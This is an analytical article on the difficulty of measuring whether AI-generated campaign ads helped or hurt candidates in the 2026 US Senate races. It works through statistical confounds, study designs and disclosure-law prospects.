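Even a damaging ad may not change who wins. When Kight asked party strategists which attacks had impressed them, strategists from both parties singled out an ad attacking Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator and former governor of Nebraska, for voting to pardon a man convicted of rape. They considered it one of the most damaging ads of the cycle, yet Ricketts was expected to win re-election. Several Republican strategists also named a series of ads about lawsuits that Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas had brought against patients with overdue medical bills. Kight doesn't describe either attack as AI-made. Both drew on things the target had actually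 done, which suggests that experienced operatives didn't think a brutal ad needed AI.

### How a national swing hides a small effect

Sponsors spend most on races where the result is in doubt, and in a bad year for Republicans those are the seats the party is most likely to lose. Before the vote, the Cook Political Report rated the Senate contests in Alaska, Iowa, Kansas, Maine, Michigan, Ohio and Texas as close, according to News From The States.

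Suppose Republicans hold ten seats. They would normally win five by 20 points and five by 3 points, and they run AI ads only in the five closer ones. If every seat swung 6 points to the Democrats, Republicans would lose all five seats where they ran AI ads and keep the other five, even if the ads had no effect.

Looking at margins instead of wins doesn't solve the problem. Take one state that Republicans would win by 4 points in a neutral year. On election day they lose it by 2. Nobody knows exactly how far the state would have swung without AI ads, so at least three explanations fit:

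| Margin in a neutral year | Swing without AI ads | Effect of AI ads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans +4 | 7 points to Democrats | Republicans gain 1 point | Democrats +2 |
| Republicans +4 | 6 points to Democrats | None | Democrats +2 |
| Republicans +4 | 5 points to Democrats | Republicans lose 1 point | Democrats +2 |

To tell a small benefit from a small backlash, an analyst would have to predict the state's swing to within a point. The national average isn't precise enough, because states differ in their candidates, economies and local scandals.

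Averaging over many races would help, but there are too few Senate races. Suppose the swing varied between states with a standard deviation of 4 points, and a lottery had decided which 17 of the 35 races got AI ads. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be

1.96 × 4 × √(1/17 + 1/18) ≈ 2.7 points.

A one-point effect would be too small to distinguish from random variation. Reducing the margin of error to one point would take about 123 races in each group. The House has enough races for that, but the AI ads were not assigned to races at random.

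Sponsors also move money during a campaign. In late October, pro-Republican spending fell considerably in the Georgia and North Carolina Senate races, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. If groups leave races they expect to lose, their late ads will be concentrated in winnable races, which makes the ads look more effective than they are. Concentrating ads on endangered seats makes them look less effective than they are, and the two biases may not cancel out.

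### How much AI ads could have mattered nationally

The spending figures put a rough limit on how much AI ads could have helped Republicans. Known AI ads made up about 3 percent of the party's ad spending. If all Republican advertising added 5 points to the party's margin in a typical race, and every dollar was equally effective, the AI ads contributed 0.15 points. Even if they were twice as effective as ordinary ads, they would have added only 0.3 points.

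A few races may have had far more AI advertising than the average, and news coverage gave some ads a free audience. One offensive ad can also become a national story, so a backlash could be large even if spending was small. But small purchases of airtime probably didn't produce a large benefit across the country, and a large backlash isn't needed to explain the defeat.

In Ohio, an ad caused a backlash that strategists could see, but Kight does not describe the ad as AI-made. Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor, ran the ad, which featured the estranged mother of his Democratic opponent, Amy Acton. Politicians in both parties condemned it. Kight reported that Ramaswamy first defended the ad and then took it off the air, and that Acton's lead grew by 6 points in one internal Republican poll after it ran.

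A party has little reason to invent a poll that embarrasses its own candidate, so the figure is worth some attention. But if each of two polls had 600 respondents, the margin of error on the change in a candidate's lead would be about 11 points. Other events between the polls could also have moved voters. The case shows that an ad made without AI can still disgust people, so a backlash against a Republican deepfake might be a reaction to its message rather than the technology.

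In Michigan, for example, nobody could separate the effect of an AI-generated card game from that of a public split among Democrats. Kight reported that Haley Stevens, who had lost the Democratic primary to El-Sayed, withdrew her support for him after a dispute over an ad she called antisemitic. El-Sayed eventually disavowed the ad. On the Sunday before the election, Stevens endorsed the Republican, Mike Rogers.

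### Studies that could separate the effects

A better design would compare voters in the same race who saw different ads. Television makes this possible, because stations serve fixed groups of counties. Two neighbouring counties in Texas may have similar voters but belong to different media markets, one where an AI ad ran heavily and one where it hardly ran.

A researcher would compare how much each county's vote had shifted since the previous Senate election. If the Republican share fell by 6 points in the county where the AI ad ran and by 5 points in the county across the border, the ad's estimated effect would be a loss of one point. The candidates and the national mood would be the same in both counties, so neither could explain the difference.

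The main difficulty is that a sponsor who runs more AI ads in a market probably runs more ads of every kind there, so a researcher would need pairs of markets with similar total advertising but different numbers of AI ads. AdImpact and Wesleyan already have much of the necessary data. But online ads and news coverage cross market borders, which would make the estimated effect smaller than the real one.

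Sponsors could run a cleaner test. A super PAC could randomly divide a state's postal areas into three groups. On streaming television, one group would see an AI attack ad, another would see a filmed ad with the same accusation, and the third would see neither. The super PAC could then survey voters in each group or compare local election results.

Campaigns more often test ads on survey panels before airing them. *Case Study*, published by the ad-testing firm Grow Progress, describes one such test. Human men and women recorded half of the voice-overs, and the other half used AI-generated male and female voices. The firm compared how persuasive the ads were and whether men and women responded better to a voice of their own gender. It called the findings a promising start for further tests, but it sells such tests and benefits from saying so. An AI-generated narrator is also a much milder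 use of AI than a fake version of an opponent.

By early December, nobody appeared to have published a media-market study or a large field experiment on the AI ads of 2026. Market comparisons take time because researchers need final results by county or precinct. Private tests may never be published, since a campaign would not want its opponents to learn how it made a deepfake effective, and a consultant would not want clients to know that his or her AI ads did badly.

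Voter polls are quicker, and ABC News' *How Democrats flipped the Senate blue* (2026) used one to explain the party's victories in key races. These polls are good at showing which groups supported whom but much worse at measuring an ad's effect, because people often don't know why they changed their minds and may not remember the ad.

### Plans after the election

Neither party appeared to have announced a change in its use of AI ads by early December. The clearest plan is still mandatory AI disclosure, which Democrats wanted before the vote, according to Axios.

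Democrats can't pass a disclosure law alone, even after retaking Congress. Control of the Senate will let them block many of Trump's nominees, as News From The States noted, but he can veto their bills until January 2029. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so they would need Republican support. Most of the Republican Party's voters already favoured banning deepfakes from campaign ads and might not object, but its sponsors would have more to lose.

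In April, a Republican operative told Axios that AI agents would eventually phone voters and try to persuade them to support the party's candidates. Unlike a television ad, a phone program is easy to test properly, because a campaign can choose at random whom to call and then check public records to see who voted. Those records don't show whom people voted for, because ballots are secret.
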